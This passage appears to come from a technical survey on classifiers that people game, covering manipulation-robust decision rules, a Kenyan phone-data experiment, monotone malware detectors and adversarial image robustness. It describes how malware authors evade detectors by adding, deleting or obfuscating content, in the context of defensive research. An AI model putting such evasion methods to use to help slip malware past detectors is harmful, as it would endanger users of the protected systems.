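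| Rule | Accuracy if nobody manipulates | Accuracy after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only x₂ | 100% | 50% |
| Accept everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Accept nobody | 50% | 50% |
| Accept only x₃ | 50% | 100% |

The obvious rule, which accepts x₂ and refuses x₁, fails because people at x₁ then report x₂. A one-sidedly robust rule can't accept x₂ unless it also accepts x₁, so it is right at most half the time. Accepting only x₃ classifies everyone correctly, because the deserving can reach x₃ and the undeserving can't. This rule works only if people manipulate their features, since it would refuse everyone if they reported truthfully.

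The same thing happens with an ordinary pass mark. Suppose applicants deserve acceptance if their score is at least 5, and everyone can inflate their score by up to 1. A published pass mark of 6 then makes no errors, because everyone who starts at 5 or above can reach it and nobody else can. But if a one-sidedly robust rule accepts 5.9, it must also accept 4.9, and therefore 3.9. In general, if it accepts a score, it must accept every lower score. If half the applicants deserve acceptance, such a rule classifies at most half of them all correctly.

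The higher pass mark is accurate only if all the deserving applicants manipulate, because an honest applicant with a score of 5.5 is refused. Zhang and Conitzer point out that vulnerable communities often don't know that manipulation helps or how to do it, so rules that reward it can increase inequality. One-sided robustness removes the disadvantage of not manipulating, and a designer may value that even where robustness lowers accuracy.

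Raising the pass mark also works with several features if a straight boundary separates the people to accept from the people to refuse. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, explain that the designer can move the whole boundary back by the distance people can travel. With curved boundaries this may be impossible. Suppose the deserving applicants all lie inside a circle of radius 1, and people can move up to 2 units. Even a rule that accepts only one point lets in everyone within 2 units of it, so no rule can accept just the circle. A small refused area inside an accepted region also disappears, because everyone in it can move out.

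Neural networks can normally approximate a boundary of any shape. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that once people respond to a network, there are some boundaries its decisions can no longer approximate. A more flexible model therefore can't always make up for the accuracy lost to manipulation.

### When manipulation has a price

The number of books in a child's home is strongly correlated with success at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can fill the attic with unread ones. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a game in which changes cost something. The designer publishes a rule f with outputs 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. An applicant with features x then chooses the features y that maximise

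f(y) − c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Acceptance instead of refusal is worth 2, so a refused applicant makes a change if it brings acceptance and costs less than 2. The designer wants the decision to be correct for the applicant's original features.

This game is equivalent to a manipulation graph with an arrow wherever the cost is below 2. The arrows may not be transitive, because two changes that cost 1.5 each are both worth making alone but may cost 3 together, which is more than acceptance is worth.

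Hardt and colleagues first consider costs of the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

which they call separable. For the books, c₁ and c₂ are both the price of a household's collection, and going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Let m be the lowest value of c₂ among the inputs that a rule accepts. An applicant at x can profitably reach an accepted input if m − c₁(x) < 2, or c₁(x) > m − 2. Whatever rule the designer publishes, then, its effect is a cut-off on c₁, and the designer only has to choose the best cut-off.

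These effective rules are simple, so they are easy to learn. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy under manipulation, even if the correct labels follow a pattern too complex to learn efficiently in the ordinary setting. Manipulation removes the detail that would have made the pattern hard to learn, so the designer loses whatever accuracy that detail could have provided.

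Other costs are harder to handle. Any cost function on a finite set of inputs is the minimum of some number k of separable ones, but the running time of Hardt and colleagues' method grows exponentially with k. They also consider costs that behave like distances, meaning that a change costs the same in both directions and a direct change never costs more than a detour: c(x, z) ≤ c(x, y) + c(y, z). For these costs, they prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no efficient algorithm can always get within 1/n^η of the best accuracy, where n is the number of inputs and η is any positive constant.

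This tolerance shrinks as n grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient method that always comes within, say, one percentage point. The network method above can still find the best one-sidedly robust rule efficiently. But when the arrows aren't transitive, that rule may be far less accurate than one that people manipulate, as in the three-input example.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that changing a review costs a spammer roughly the revenue lost by the change. Removing a link to malware, for example, is expensive because the link is the purpose of the message. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even with only a little gaming and considerable errors in the assumed costs. However, Krishnaswamy and colleagues observe that the experiment required an invented cost function.

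### Measuring costs in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) gives a fuller account of the Kenyan phone experiment, which measured the costs of manipulation directly. An app recorded more than 1,000 features of how each participant used a phone, and offered a new challenge every week. In the control weeks, participants received a flat payment and had no reason to change their behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The resulting changes showed how costly each behaviour was to manipulate.

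In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants it classified as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary rule or to one designed to withstand manipulation. They also varied whether participants saw the formula and a calculator showing how much they would earn by changing their behaviour.

The model behind the robust rule assumes that small changes are cheap and large ones disproportionately expensive. If a person's usual level of some behaviour is x₀, changing it to x costs ½c(x − x₀)². A rule that pays β per unit then leads the person to choose

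x = x₀ + β/c.

The ordinary rule for income paid 0.625 cents more for each outgoing call and 0.395 cents less for each outgoing text. The estimated values of c were 0.48 for calls and 0.035 for texts, so the model predicts that a typical participant would make about 0.625/0.48 = 1.3 more calls a week and send about 0.395/0.035 = 11 fewer texts. The robust rule paid almost as much for calls but reduced the penalty for each text to 0.107 cents. It also added a similar penalty for texts sent or received in the evening, which were harder to change.

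If everyone responded equally, such changes would do little harm to accuracy. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) explain in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* that the designer could correct for them by adjusting the constant in the formula, just as a pass mark of 6 corrects for an extra point. But participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. A person's score then reflects both income and skill at gaming, and no single correction separates the two.

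The robust rule generally gives less weight to the behaviours for which this confusion is greatest. But if the people the designer wants to select also find it easier to manipulate, the manipulation is itself informative, and the manipulated behaviour may deserve more weight. For this reason, manipulation improves even an ordinary rule's predictions in one simulation in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

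The next table shows the typical error in dollars across all the characteristics the app tried to predict. The error is the root mean squared difference between what the rule paid participants and what they should have received given their true characteristics.

| Rule | No incentive to manipulate | Incentive, secret formula | Incentive, published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
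| Robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule's formula caused the 23% loss mentioned earlier. Replacing a secret ordinary rule with a published robust one raised the error by only 9.3%, slightly more than the roughly 8% reported in the 2020 version of the study. On clean data, where people had no incentive to manipulate, the robust rule's error was about 2% higher than the ordinary rule's.

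When all the characteristics are combined, the robust rule's advantage under publication is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.495). The experiment is good evidence that people game published formulas and that anticipating this helps. But phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so we can learn less from it about how much accuracy a highly predictive rule would lose.

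The method worked even though its cost model was inexact. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the published ordinary rule, much higher than the actual $4.64, but it was better at ranking rules than at predicting their errors. The 2026 appendix suggests that the method succeeds by avoiding rules that are especially easy to manipulate, rather than by predicting people's exact responses. The researchers also asked 171 people to guess how participants would respond to incentives. The costs implied by these guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses still reduced the error for income under publication from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for a rule based on the measured costs.

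An invariant rule would have been useless in this setting because participants could change their phone use in so many ways. Björkegren and colleagues simulated dropping only the features that are easiest to manipulate and found that this also discards useful information, sometimes so much that predictions get worse. The robust rule keeps manipulable features but weights them according to how people will respond.

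Companies more often retrain a rule on new data after people have adapted to the old one. In a simulated example with three behaviours, retraining never produced a stable rule. The first rule relied on an easily changed behaviour, and its mean squared error was about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining moved the weight to other behaviours, and the error fell to about 1,500. People then had little reason to manipulate the first behaviour, so it looked informative again. The next rule relied on it, and the error returned to about 4,200, compared with about 7 for the robust rule.

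In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. Retraining fits each new rule to behaviour under the previous one, whereas the robust method accounts for how behaviour will change under the new rule.

### Hiding or randomising the rule

Secrecy worked fairly well in the Kenyan experiment. Participants who knew only what the app was trying to predict often guessed wrongly how to influence it, and 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against the direction the formula rewarded. When the researchers published the formula, 75% went in the rewarded direction. Many of the individual estimates were imprecise, but the contrast fits how little the ordinary rule's error rose, from $3.66 to $3.78, when participants had an incentive but did not know the formula.

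One comparison in the 2026 appendix is less favourable to secrecy. It leaves out participants whom the app had earlier paid to change a behaviour used in the rule they now faced. Among the rest, the ordinary rule's error was $5.12 when it was secret and $4.68 when it was published. The $5.12 figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of $0.45, so the comparison doesn't show that secrecy does harm. When both rules were published, the robust rule still had the lower error, at $4.11.

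Each challenge also lasted only a week, and the participants weren't professional fraudsters. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who studied an African digital lender's decisions for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate test data. Once he worked out the algorithm, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A secret rule can therefore seem reliable for a long time and then fail suddenly. Hardt and colleagues also don't regard secrecy as a robust solution.

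Uncertainty about a rule doesn't necessarily discourage people from manipulating it either. In the Kenyan model, people care only about their average payment, so a person who is unsure whether a text costs 0.2 or 0.6 cents behaves as if it cost 0.4. If people dislike risk, uncertainty does reduce manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues (2023) note that a designer could create uncertainty by hiding the rule or adding randomness. But people would then know less about how the system judges them.

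Randomisation can also remove the incentive to manipulate, even when the designer publishes the exact odds. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, applicants deserve acceptance from 5 upwards, acceptance is worth $100, and each point of inflation costs $20. The designer sets the chance of acceptance at zero for scores up to 2.5, then raises it steadily to 100% at 7.5. An extra point raises the chance by at most 20 percentage points, which is worth $20, so nobody gains by inflating a score.

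| Rule | Accuracy | Average spending on inflation per accepted applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rule that nobody gains by manipulating | 50% | $0 |
| Chance of acceptance rises from 2.5 to 7.5 | 87.5% | $0 |
| Pass mark of 10 | 100% | $50 |

The pass mark of 10 makes no errors because applicants will inflate their scores by up to five points to get a place, so only those who start at 5 or above reach it. But the successful applicants spend half the value of their places on getting them. The lottery avoids this waste but makes some wrong decisions, refusing 40% of applicants with a score of 5.5 and accepting 40% of those with 4.5. It also works only if each applicant gets a single draw, since someone who can apply repeatedly under different names will eventually be accepted with any score above 2.5.

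## Malware detectors that added content cannot sway

Malware detection is the clearest practical test of one-sided robustness. Malware authors want only one output, "benign", and many of their possible changes are easy to make in one direction but hard in the other. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) contrasts malware with a forged email that contains a bank's logo. The forger can alter the logo only slightly, because the recipient has to recognise it. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so a malware author can change any number of them as long as the program still works.

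Content is easier to add to malware than to remove. A program still works if it contains an extra section that it never uses, and standard tools can add one automatically. To remove a library function that the program relies on, an attacker has to achieve the same effect another way. That may require the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have.

Attackers can defeat many malware detectors just by adding content to a file. Herzog and colleagues describe an earlier attack on PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF documents, in which inserted content reduced scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. No useful detector can have an output that additions never change, so designers aim only to ensure that additions never turn "malicious" into "benign".

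### Features that can only rise

Let φ(P) be the list of features that a detector extracts from a program P, and let f be a classifier that turns this list into a score. The detector flags P if f(φ(P)) is at least a threshold τ. For two lists of features, x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in x′ than in x. Additions can't turn "malicious" into "benign" if

- the features can only rise: φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) whenever an action turns P into P′; and
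- the classifier is monotone: f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′.

Together these conditions give f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), so if the detector flags P, it also flags P′. This holds after any number of additions, even if the author knows every detail of the detector.

Even if added content can only raise a detector's features, it can still lower the malware score unless the classifier is monotone, meaning that its score never falls when a feature rises. Suppose one feature is 1 if a program imports a function common in harmless software, and 0 otherwise. Adding content can only raise this feature, but an ordinary classifier gives it a negative weight, so malware authors can easily lower the score by adding the import.

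A monotone classifier isn't enough if added content can lower some of its features. Suppose one feature is the share of a program's text strings that look suspicious. If 30 of 100 strings look suspicious, the share is 30%. Adding 100 harmless strings lowers the share to 15%, and a monotone score may fall with it, even though the number of suspicious strings is still 30. Gimenez and colleagues therefore advise against features based on proportions.

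Detectors that monitor a running program can use the same principle. The log of the program's activity only grows, so a monotone detector can raise an alarm early and never has to withdraw it.

### The monotone detector of 2018

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built such a detector from the features of an earlier one. For each category of features, they considered in which directions a malware author could easily change them. They discarded features that could easily be changed in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept 8 of the 13 categories at least in part, including the functions a program imports and the files it opens.

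Some features had to be redefined so that an attacker could only raise them. A digital signature from a trusted company is easy to strip from a program but hard to obtain, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing. Many authors hide their code with tools called packers. If each packer had its own feature, an author could easily lower one feature and raise another by switching packers, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer. Counts became a series of yes/no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.

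Incer and colleagues used data on 1.1 million programs between 2011 and 2014 from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They counted a program as malicious if at least four products flagged it. To imitate real use, they chose five dates, and for each one they trained on earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% of malware on average and falsely flagged 0.9% of harmless programs. The monotone classifier detected 61.9% and falsely flagged 1.0%.

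Incer and colleagues call this loss of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from monotonicity, because the monotone classifier also had fewer features, about 100,000 instead of 200,000. The guarantee applies only to malware that the detector would catch without an attack, and the monotone classifier misses 38% even then.

A detector can recover most of the lost detections by flagging a program if either the monotone or the ordinary classifier flags it. Each classifier then needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false alarm rate near 1%. One such combination detected 73% of the malware, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone. Added content can't hide the 56% that the monotone classifier detected, but it can still hide the other 17%.

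Microsoft adopted the idea in its Defender antivirus software in late 2018. Its monotone classifiers detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both kinds together. Each month, one monotone classifier blocks malware that the others miss, on an average of 200,000 devices.

Microsoft's experience also shows that attackers can find practical ways to make changes thought to be difficult. Some criminals impersonated registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates, which they used to sign malware. Incer and colleagues had limited this risk by accepting only well-known signers that had never signed malware in their training data. Microsoft's monotone classifiers ignore signatures.

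### Forty hand-picked features

Gimenez and colleagues tested how much a detector's resistance to manipulation depends on its features and how much on its classifier. They chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections in a program and the number of functions it imports. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, many of which a malware author can easily lower.

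The detectors were trained on 12,000 malicious programs from 120 families and 12,000 harmless ones. The test set contained 55,000 malicious programs from 550 other families and 4,611 harmless programs, so the detectors had to recognise unfamiliar malware.

The next table gives each detector's ranking quality and resistance. Ranking quality is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that the detector scores a random malicious program higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. To measure resistance, the researchers ran eight automated attacks on each of 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught. Resistance is the share of these programs that it still caught after every attack.

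| Classifier | Ranking quality, hand-picked | Resistance, hand-picked | Ranking quality, EMBER | Resistance, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
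| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

On EMBER, the monotone network was less resistant than the ordinary one, which confirms that monotonicity doesn't help when malware authors can lower the features' values. With the hand-picked features, both monotone classifiers resisted every attack, as guaranteed.

The guarantee substantially lowered ranking quality, mostly because of monotonicity. Replacing EMBER with the hand-picked features lowered the ordinary network's ranking quality by only 1.7 points, but making the network monotone then lowered it by another 20.9. On EMBER, monotonicity lowered ranking quality by only 4.2 points, perhaps because EMBER's thousands of features include more signs of malware to replace the signs of harmlessness that a monotone classifier can't use.

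The ordinary network with hand-picked features also resisted every attack, and its ranking quality was much better. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, with 94.6% and 98.5%. But these results cover only eight attacks, each limited to a minute per program. Nothing prevents a different attack from succeeding against an ordinary classifier by raising the right features.

### Learning which features can only rise

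Choosing features by hand requires an expert, so Gimenez and colleagues also tried to learn which features to use from 1,033 examples of altered malware. Their simplest method keeps only the EMBER features whose values never decreased in any example. With these features, monotone boosted trees resisted every attack and had a ranking quality of 86.7%, compared with 76.2% with the features the expert chose.

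Discarding every feature whose value an author can lower wastes information. Suppose an author can replace a call to CreateFile with one to a similar function, CreateFileEx. This lowers the first function's count by one and raises the second's by one. A detector can't safely use the first count, but the sum of the two doesn't change.

A system called ERDALT learns such combinations. It multiplies the features by a matrix L and passes the result to a monotone network. Training pushes L towards values for which Lδ ≥ 0 for every change δ that an action makes to the features. If a series of actions changes the features by δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ, then

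Lφ(P′) − Lφ(P) = L(δ₁ + … + δₙ) = Lδ₁ + … + Lδₙ ≥ 0,

so the new features can only rise. In the example, δ is (−1, 1), and the row (1, 1) of L gives −1 + 1 = 0. The argument assumes that there are finitely many possible changes δ, that the designer knows them all, and that training fully achieves Lδ ≥ 0.

Gimenez and colleagues tested the matrix and the monotone restriction separately on EMBER:

| Network | Ranking quality | Resistance |
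|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Matrix only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Matrix and monotone (ERDALT) | 93.0% | 96.0% |

ERDALT was more resistant than the ordinary network and ranked programs slightly better. But 4% of the programs still evaded it, so the learned features didn't meet the conditions of the proof. Gimenez and colleagues describe the system as only empirically robust.

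### Is every robust detector monotone?

The design of ERDALT rests on a proposition that every robust detector is a monotone classifier after suitable processing of its features. Gimenez and colleagues state that if a detector is robust, there are functions g and h for which

f(φ(P)) = f(h(g(φ(P)))) for every program P,

and the combined function f(h(·)) is monotone. Here g turns the original features into new ones, and f(h(·)) computes the score from them.

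As stated, the proposition is true of every detector, including one that a single addition can fool. Let g be f itself, so that the only new feature is the score, and let h(v) be any list of features with score v. Then f(h(v)) = v, which is monotone. The proposition holds this broadly because it allows additions to lower the new features, which happens here whenever additions lower the detector's score.

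The proof assumes a stronger form of robustness than the paper defines. The definition requires only that a flagged program stay flagged, while the proof assumes that no action lowers the score. With a threshold of 0.5, an action that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.6 satisfies the definition but violates the assumption. This difference doesn't invalidate the proposition, because the rest of the proof never uses the assumption.

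A detector's decisions are robust exactly when they come from a monotone classifier applied to features that no action can lower. We have already seen that such a classifier is robust. For the converse, take a robust detector and use its decision as the only feature, with 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign". No action can lower this feature, because the detector is robust, and a classifier that outputs the feature unchanged is monotone.

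This construction preserves the decisions at one threshold but not the scores. The same result holds for scores if no action lowers them, which is equivalent to robustness at every threshold. For example, an action that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.6 changes the decision at a threshold of 0.8. Herzog and colleagues cite the proposition as proof that adding features must never lower the score, but robust decisions at a single threshold don't require this.

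Even the corrected result does little to help designers build a detector. It shows that they lose nothing by considering only monotone classifiers, if they find the right features. But the proof derives those features from a robust detector, which is what the designers are trying to build.

### Max-pooling

Herzog and colleagues (2026) found a way to learn useful features whose values can never fall when content is added to an app. They work with Android apps, and a standard tool describes each app as a set of text strings, such as the name of the permission to send text messages. Adding code to an app can add strings to this set but doesn't remove any.

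Many detectors add up the evidence from an app's strings, so harmless strings can cancel suspicious ones. Suppose a detector flags apps with a score above zero, and an app has two suspicious strings worth 1.5 and 0.5. Adding seven harmless strings worth −0.3 each lowers the total to −0.1, so the detector no longer flags the app. Herzog and colleagues show that the first layer of an ordinary neural network also computes such sums.

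The malware detector MalSets first uses a general-purpose text encoder to turn each string in an app into a list of 3,072 numbers. A small network then converts each list separately into 200 non-negative numbers. Next, MalSets applies max-pooling, which keeps the largest number across all strings at each of the 200 positions instead of summing them. The score is a weighted sum of these 200 maxima plus a constant, and no weight is negative.

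Suppose there are only two positions, and an app has two strings with the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). The maxima, r₁ and r₂, are 0.9 and 0.4. If the app's author adds a harmless string with the values (0.1, 0.7), r₁ stays at 0.9 and r₂ rises to 0.7. The table compares a monotone score with one that has a negative weight. A score above zero means "malicious".

| App | Maxima | Monotone score, 2r₁ + r₂ − 1.5 | Score with a negative weight, 2r₁ − 3r₂ |
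|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| With the added string | (0.9, 0.7) | 1.0 | −0.3 |

In general, if an app has the set of strings S and the author adds the set T, each maximum becomes

rⱼ(S ∪ T) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(T)) ≥ rⱼ(S).

The maxima are therefore features that added content can never lower, whatever the small network has learned. Only the final weights need a restriction, whereas an ordinary network needs one in every layer.

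Another weakness of existing detectors is that they usually recognise only a fixed list of strings chosen during training, often 10,000 of them, but 85% of the distinct strings in the later apps never appeared in the training year. MalSets addresses this with a text encoder that can process any string.

### Results on Android apps

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, adjusted its settings on apps from the next six months, and tested it on apps from the following 30 months, up to December 2024. Every month, they updated the detector with correct labels for the 400 apps it had classified with the least confidence, as if a human analyst had examined those apps.

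Five attackers inserted up to 100 pieces of harmless code into each malicious app. Two chose the pieces at random, two used the detector's responses to guide their choice, and one had complete knowledge of the detector. To save time, the researchers calculated how the insertions would change each app's features instead of building and running every altered app.

The comparison uses the F1 score, which ignores the many harmless apps that a detector correctly passes:

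F1 = 2D / (2D + A + M),

where D is the number of malicious apps detected, A the number of false alarms and M the number of malicious apps missed. The next table shows results for the attacker with complete knowledge. In its last column, the altered apps also replace the originals in the monthly training. DRMD, TIF and RAMDA are neural networks from earlier studies.

| Detector | Clean F1 | Detected malware that then evades | F1 under attack | F1 under attack, with training on altered apps |
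|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotone restriction | 48.1% | 96.5% | 2.3% | 36.7% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 100% | 0% | 32.3% |
| TIF | 39.6% | 100% | 0% | 1.9% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 100% | 0% | 9.1% |
| RAMDA | 36.3% | 64.4% | 15.2% | 25.2% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% | 23.9% |

None of the five attackers evaded MalSets or the other fully monotone detectors. Partial measures did not prevent evasion. With max-pooling but no monotone restriction, 96.5% of detected malware could still evade, and the attackers evaded an ordinary network with non-negative weights only in its last layer every time.

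All these detectors make many errors, even on unaltered apps. If a detector with an F1 of 38.4% has as many false alarms as missed malicious apps, it detects only 38.4% of malware, and most of its alarms are false.

The monotone restriction lowers MalSets' clean F1 by 9.7 points, or 20.2%. The same restriction lowers clean F1 by 22.8% for an older linear detector and by 37.2% for boosted trees. MalSets' proportional loss is only slightly smaller than the linear detector's. It does much better under the restriction mainly because its unrestricted version is so accurate.

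A monotone detector can't avoid some errors, because it can't treat any feature as a sign that an app is harmless. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, a detector that flags the malicious app must flag the harmless one too. Herzog and colleagues find that this problem affects 32% of the malware when detectors use the fixed list of 10,000 strings, but only 3% when they use all strings.

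Whether the guarantee is worthwhile also depends on how quickly defenders can respond. When the monthly training included altered apps, the unrestricted version's F1 recovered to 36.7%, close to MalSets' 38.4%. When the attacker altered apps further, so that the detector was no longer unsure about them, F1 recovered to only 30.3%. Even against the weaker attack, about a quarter of the malware that the unrestricted version initially detected still escaped.

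### Removal and obfuscation

The guarantee covers only changes that leave all the original features in place. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation, which disguises code by rewriting it, although both are feasible. Monotonicity does not protect MalSets against the removal of harmless features, although they say it does. Because adding a feature can never lower a monotone score, removing one can never raise it and may lower it. In the two-position example, removing the string with the values (0.2, 0.4) lowers the second maximum to 0.1 and the score from 0.7 to 0.4, even if the string is harmless.

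Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, measured how much deleting content can help an attacker evade detection. A PDF document is a tree of objects, and they checked whether a classifier would still flag a malicious document after every possible insertion or deletion in a given number of the tree's main branches. A monotone classifier still flagged about 99% of the documents whatever an attacker inserted. But it reliably flagged only 6% to 9% if the attacker could delete content from any one branch, and none if the attacker could delete from two.

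Many of those deletions would also disable the malware, so the figures exaggerate the practical danger. Chen and colleagues therefore tested an attack that moved and deleted content, and checked that each altered document was still malicious. The attack evaded a monotone classifier on every document tested, changing at most ten features. The monotone classifiers also raised false alarms on nearly 2% of harmless documents, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary network.

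Obfuscation causes similar problems for Android detectors. *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) reports that most of the detectors it tested became less accurate when apps were obfuscated. Two held up better because they check for selected system functions, whose names the obfuscation left largely intact. The study also notes that some detectors read only a limited amount of each app, so malicious code can be in the part they don't read. Adding content might push existing features past that limit, which could lower the feature values the detector computes.

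Another approach guarantees the output against every kind of change to the features, up to a certain size. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) does this by adding random noise to groups of features during training and use, and estimating for each program how large a change can be without altering its label. The guarantee can cover removals, but a malware author who can add unlimited content can exceed any fixed limit.

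Chen and colleagues combined the two kinds of guarantee. They trained a network to minimise its ordinary errors plus an upper bound on its errors under the worst permitted change. The permitted changes included unlimited insertions, and deletions within one branch. The network provably flagged 89% of malicious test documents under any insertion and 99% under any deletion within one branch, with false alarms on 1.9% of harmless documents. It still detected 44% of the malicious documents after a three-week attack designed against it that combined moves, insertions and deletions.

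## Small changes to images

An adversary who can repeatedly make slight changes to every pixel can turn any image into any other, so only a constant classifier is invariant to such changes everywhere. Researchers therefore ask for local robustness around typical images. They choose a size ε and count a test image as a success if the classifier labels it correctly and no change of size up to ε alters the label.

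Nobody can try every change, so researchers use two methods to estimate the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every change up to ε. They can attack each image with the best methods they know and measure the accuracy under attack, which a stronger attack might lower. Or they can try to prove that no change up to ε alters the label. The share of images that have both a correct label and such a proof is the certified accuracy, which may be too low because a proof can fail for a safe image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof shows only that a label is stable. If the classifier mislabels an image, the proof guarantees the same wrong label for every change up to ε.

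### Measuring the size of a change

A colour image has three brightness values per pixel, which we scale to run from 0 to 1. The size of a change to the image depends on the norm, the formula that combines the changes to these values into one number. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one value, the ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 size is the number of values changed.

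For example, a picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If every value changes by 8 brightness levels out of 255, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 ≈ 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. If a single value changes from 0 to 1, the change has a size of 1 in all three norms. A classifier can therefore be robust in one norm and fragile in another.

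### A limit that applies to every classifier

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) proved a limit that holds regardless of how a classifier works. They treat every possible image of a given size as a point in a graph and join two images if they differ in exactly one brightness value. The number of steps between two images is then the number of values in which they differ.

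A class is the set of all images to which the classifier gives one label. Dai and Gifford call a class interesting if it isn't empty and contains at most half of all possible images, so at most one class can be too large to be interesting. For images n pixels wide and n pixels high, with h values per pixel, they prove that in any interesting class, fewer than a share

2e^(−2c²)

of the images keep their label under every change to up to 2 + c√h·n values. The constant c can be any positive number.

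Many networks for ImageNet take images with n = 224 and h = 3, or 150,528 values per image. For c = 1.63, an adversary can change the label of more than 99% of the images in the class by altering 634 of those values, about 0.4%.

To prove this, let R be the set of robust images in a class C. Every image within the permitted number of steps of R must also lie in C, since otherwise some image in R would not be robust. Sets in this kind of graph grow quickly as we add their neighbours. With c = 1.63, the set of all images within 634 steps of R is about 100 times as large as R. All of these images are in C, so R can be at most about 1% of C.

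A simple classifier shows why so many images lie near a boundary. It labels a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels "dark" if fewer than 5,000 of its 10,000 pixels are white, and "light" otherwise. The number of white pixels in a random image has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. About 95% of images therefore have between 4,900 and 5,100 white pixels, and changing about 100 pixels is enough to change their label. Dai and Gifford use a rule of this kind to show that nobody can improve their limit by more than a constant factor.

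The theorem is less relevant to photographs than its title suggests, because it counts all possible images equally, and nearly all of them look like random static. The "stop sign" class would include any static that the classifier labels "stop sign", and the real photographs could all be among the robust 1%.

The theorem also allows robustness to the changes that researchers usually study. For ℓ2 changes to 224-pixel images with 256 brightness levels, Dai and Gifford's formula gives a limit of about 6.3 at the same 99% share, while most tests use sizes between 0.1 and 1. For ℓ∞ changes, the limit approaches the whole brightness range, so it doesn't restrict robustness.

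The theorem also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who labels each image shown on a screen or declines to, while a computer stores the answers so that a repeated image gets the same label. If the person declines to label at least half of all possible images because they look like static, the labelled images form an interesting class, and a small change can make most of them unlabelled. Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings, since a few thin lines can add a recognisable parachute to a photograph while changing very few pixels. Some changes that the theorem counts as small should therefore change the answer, and the theorem doesn't show that a classifier must be sensitive to changes that shouldn't.

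### Data in which accuracy requires fragile features

A second pessimistic result applies directly to typical inputs, but only for artificial data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a data distribution in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018). The correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

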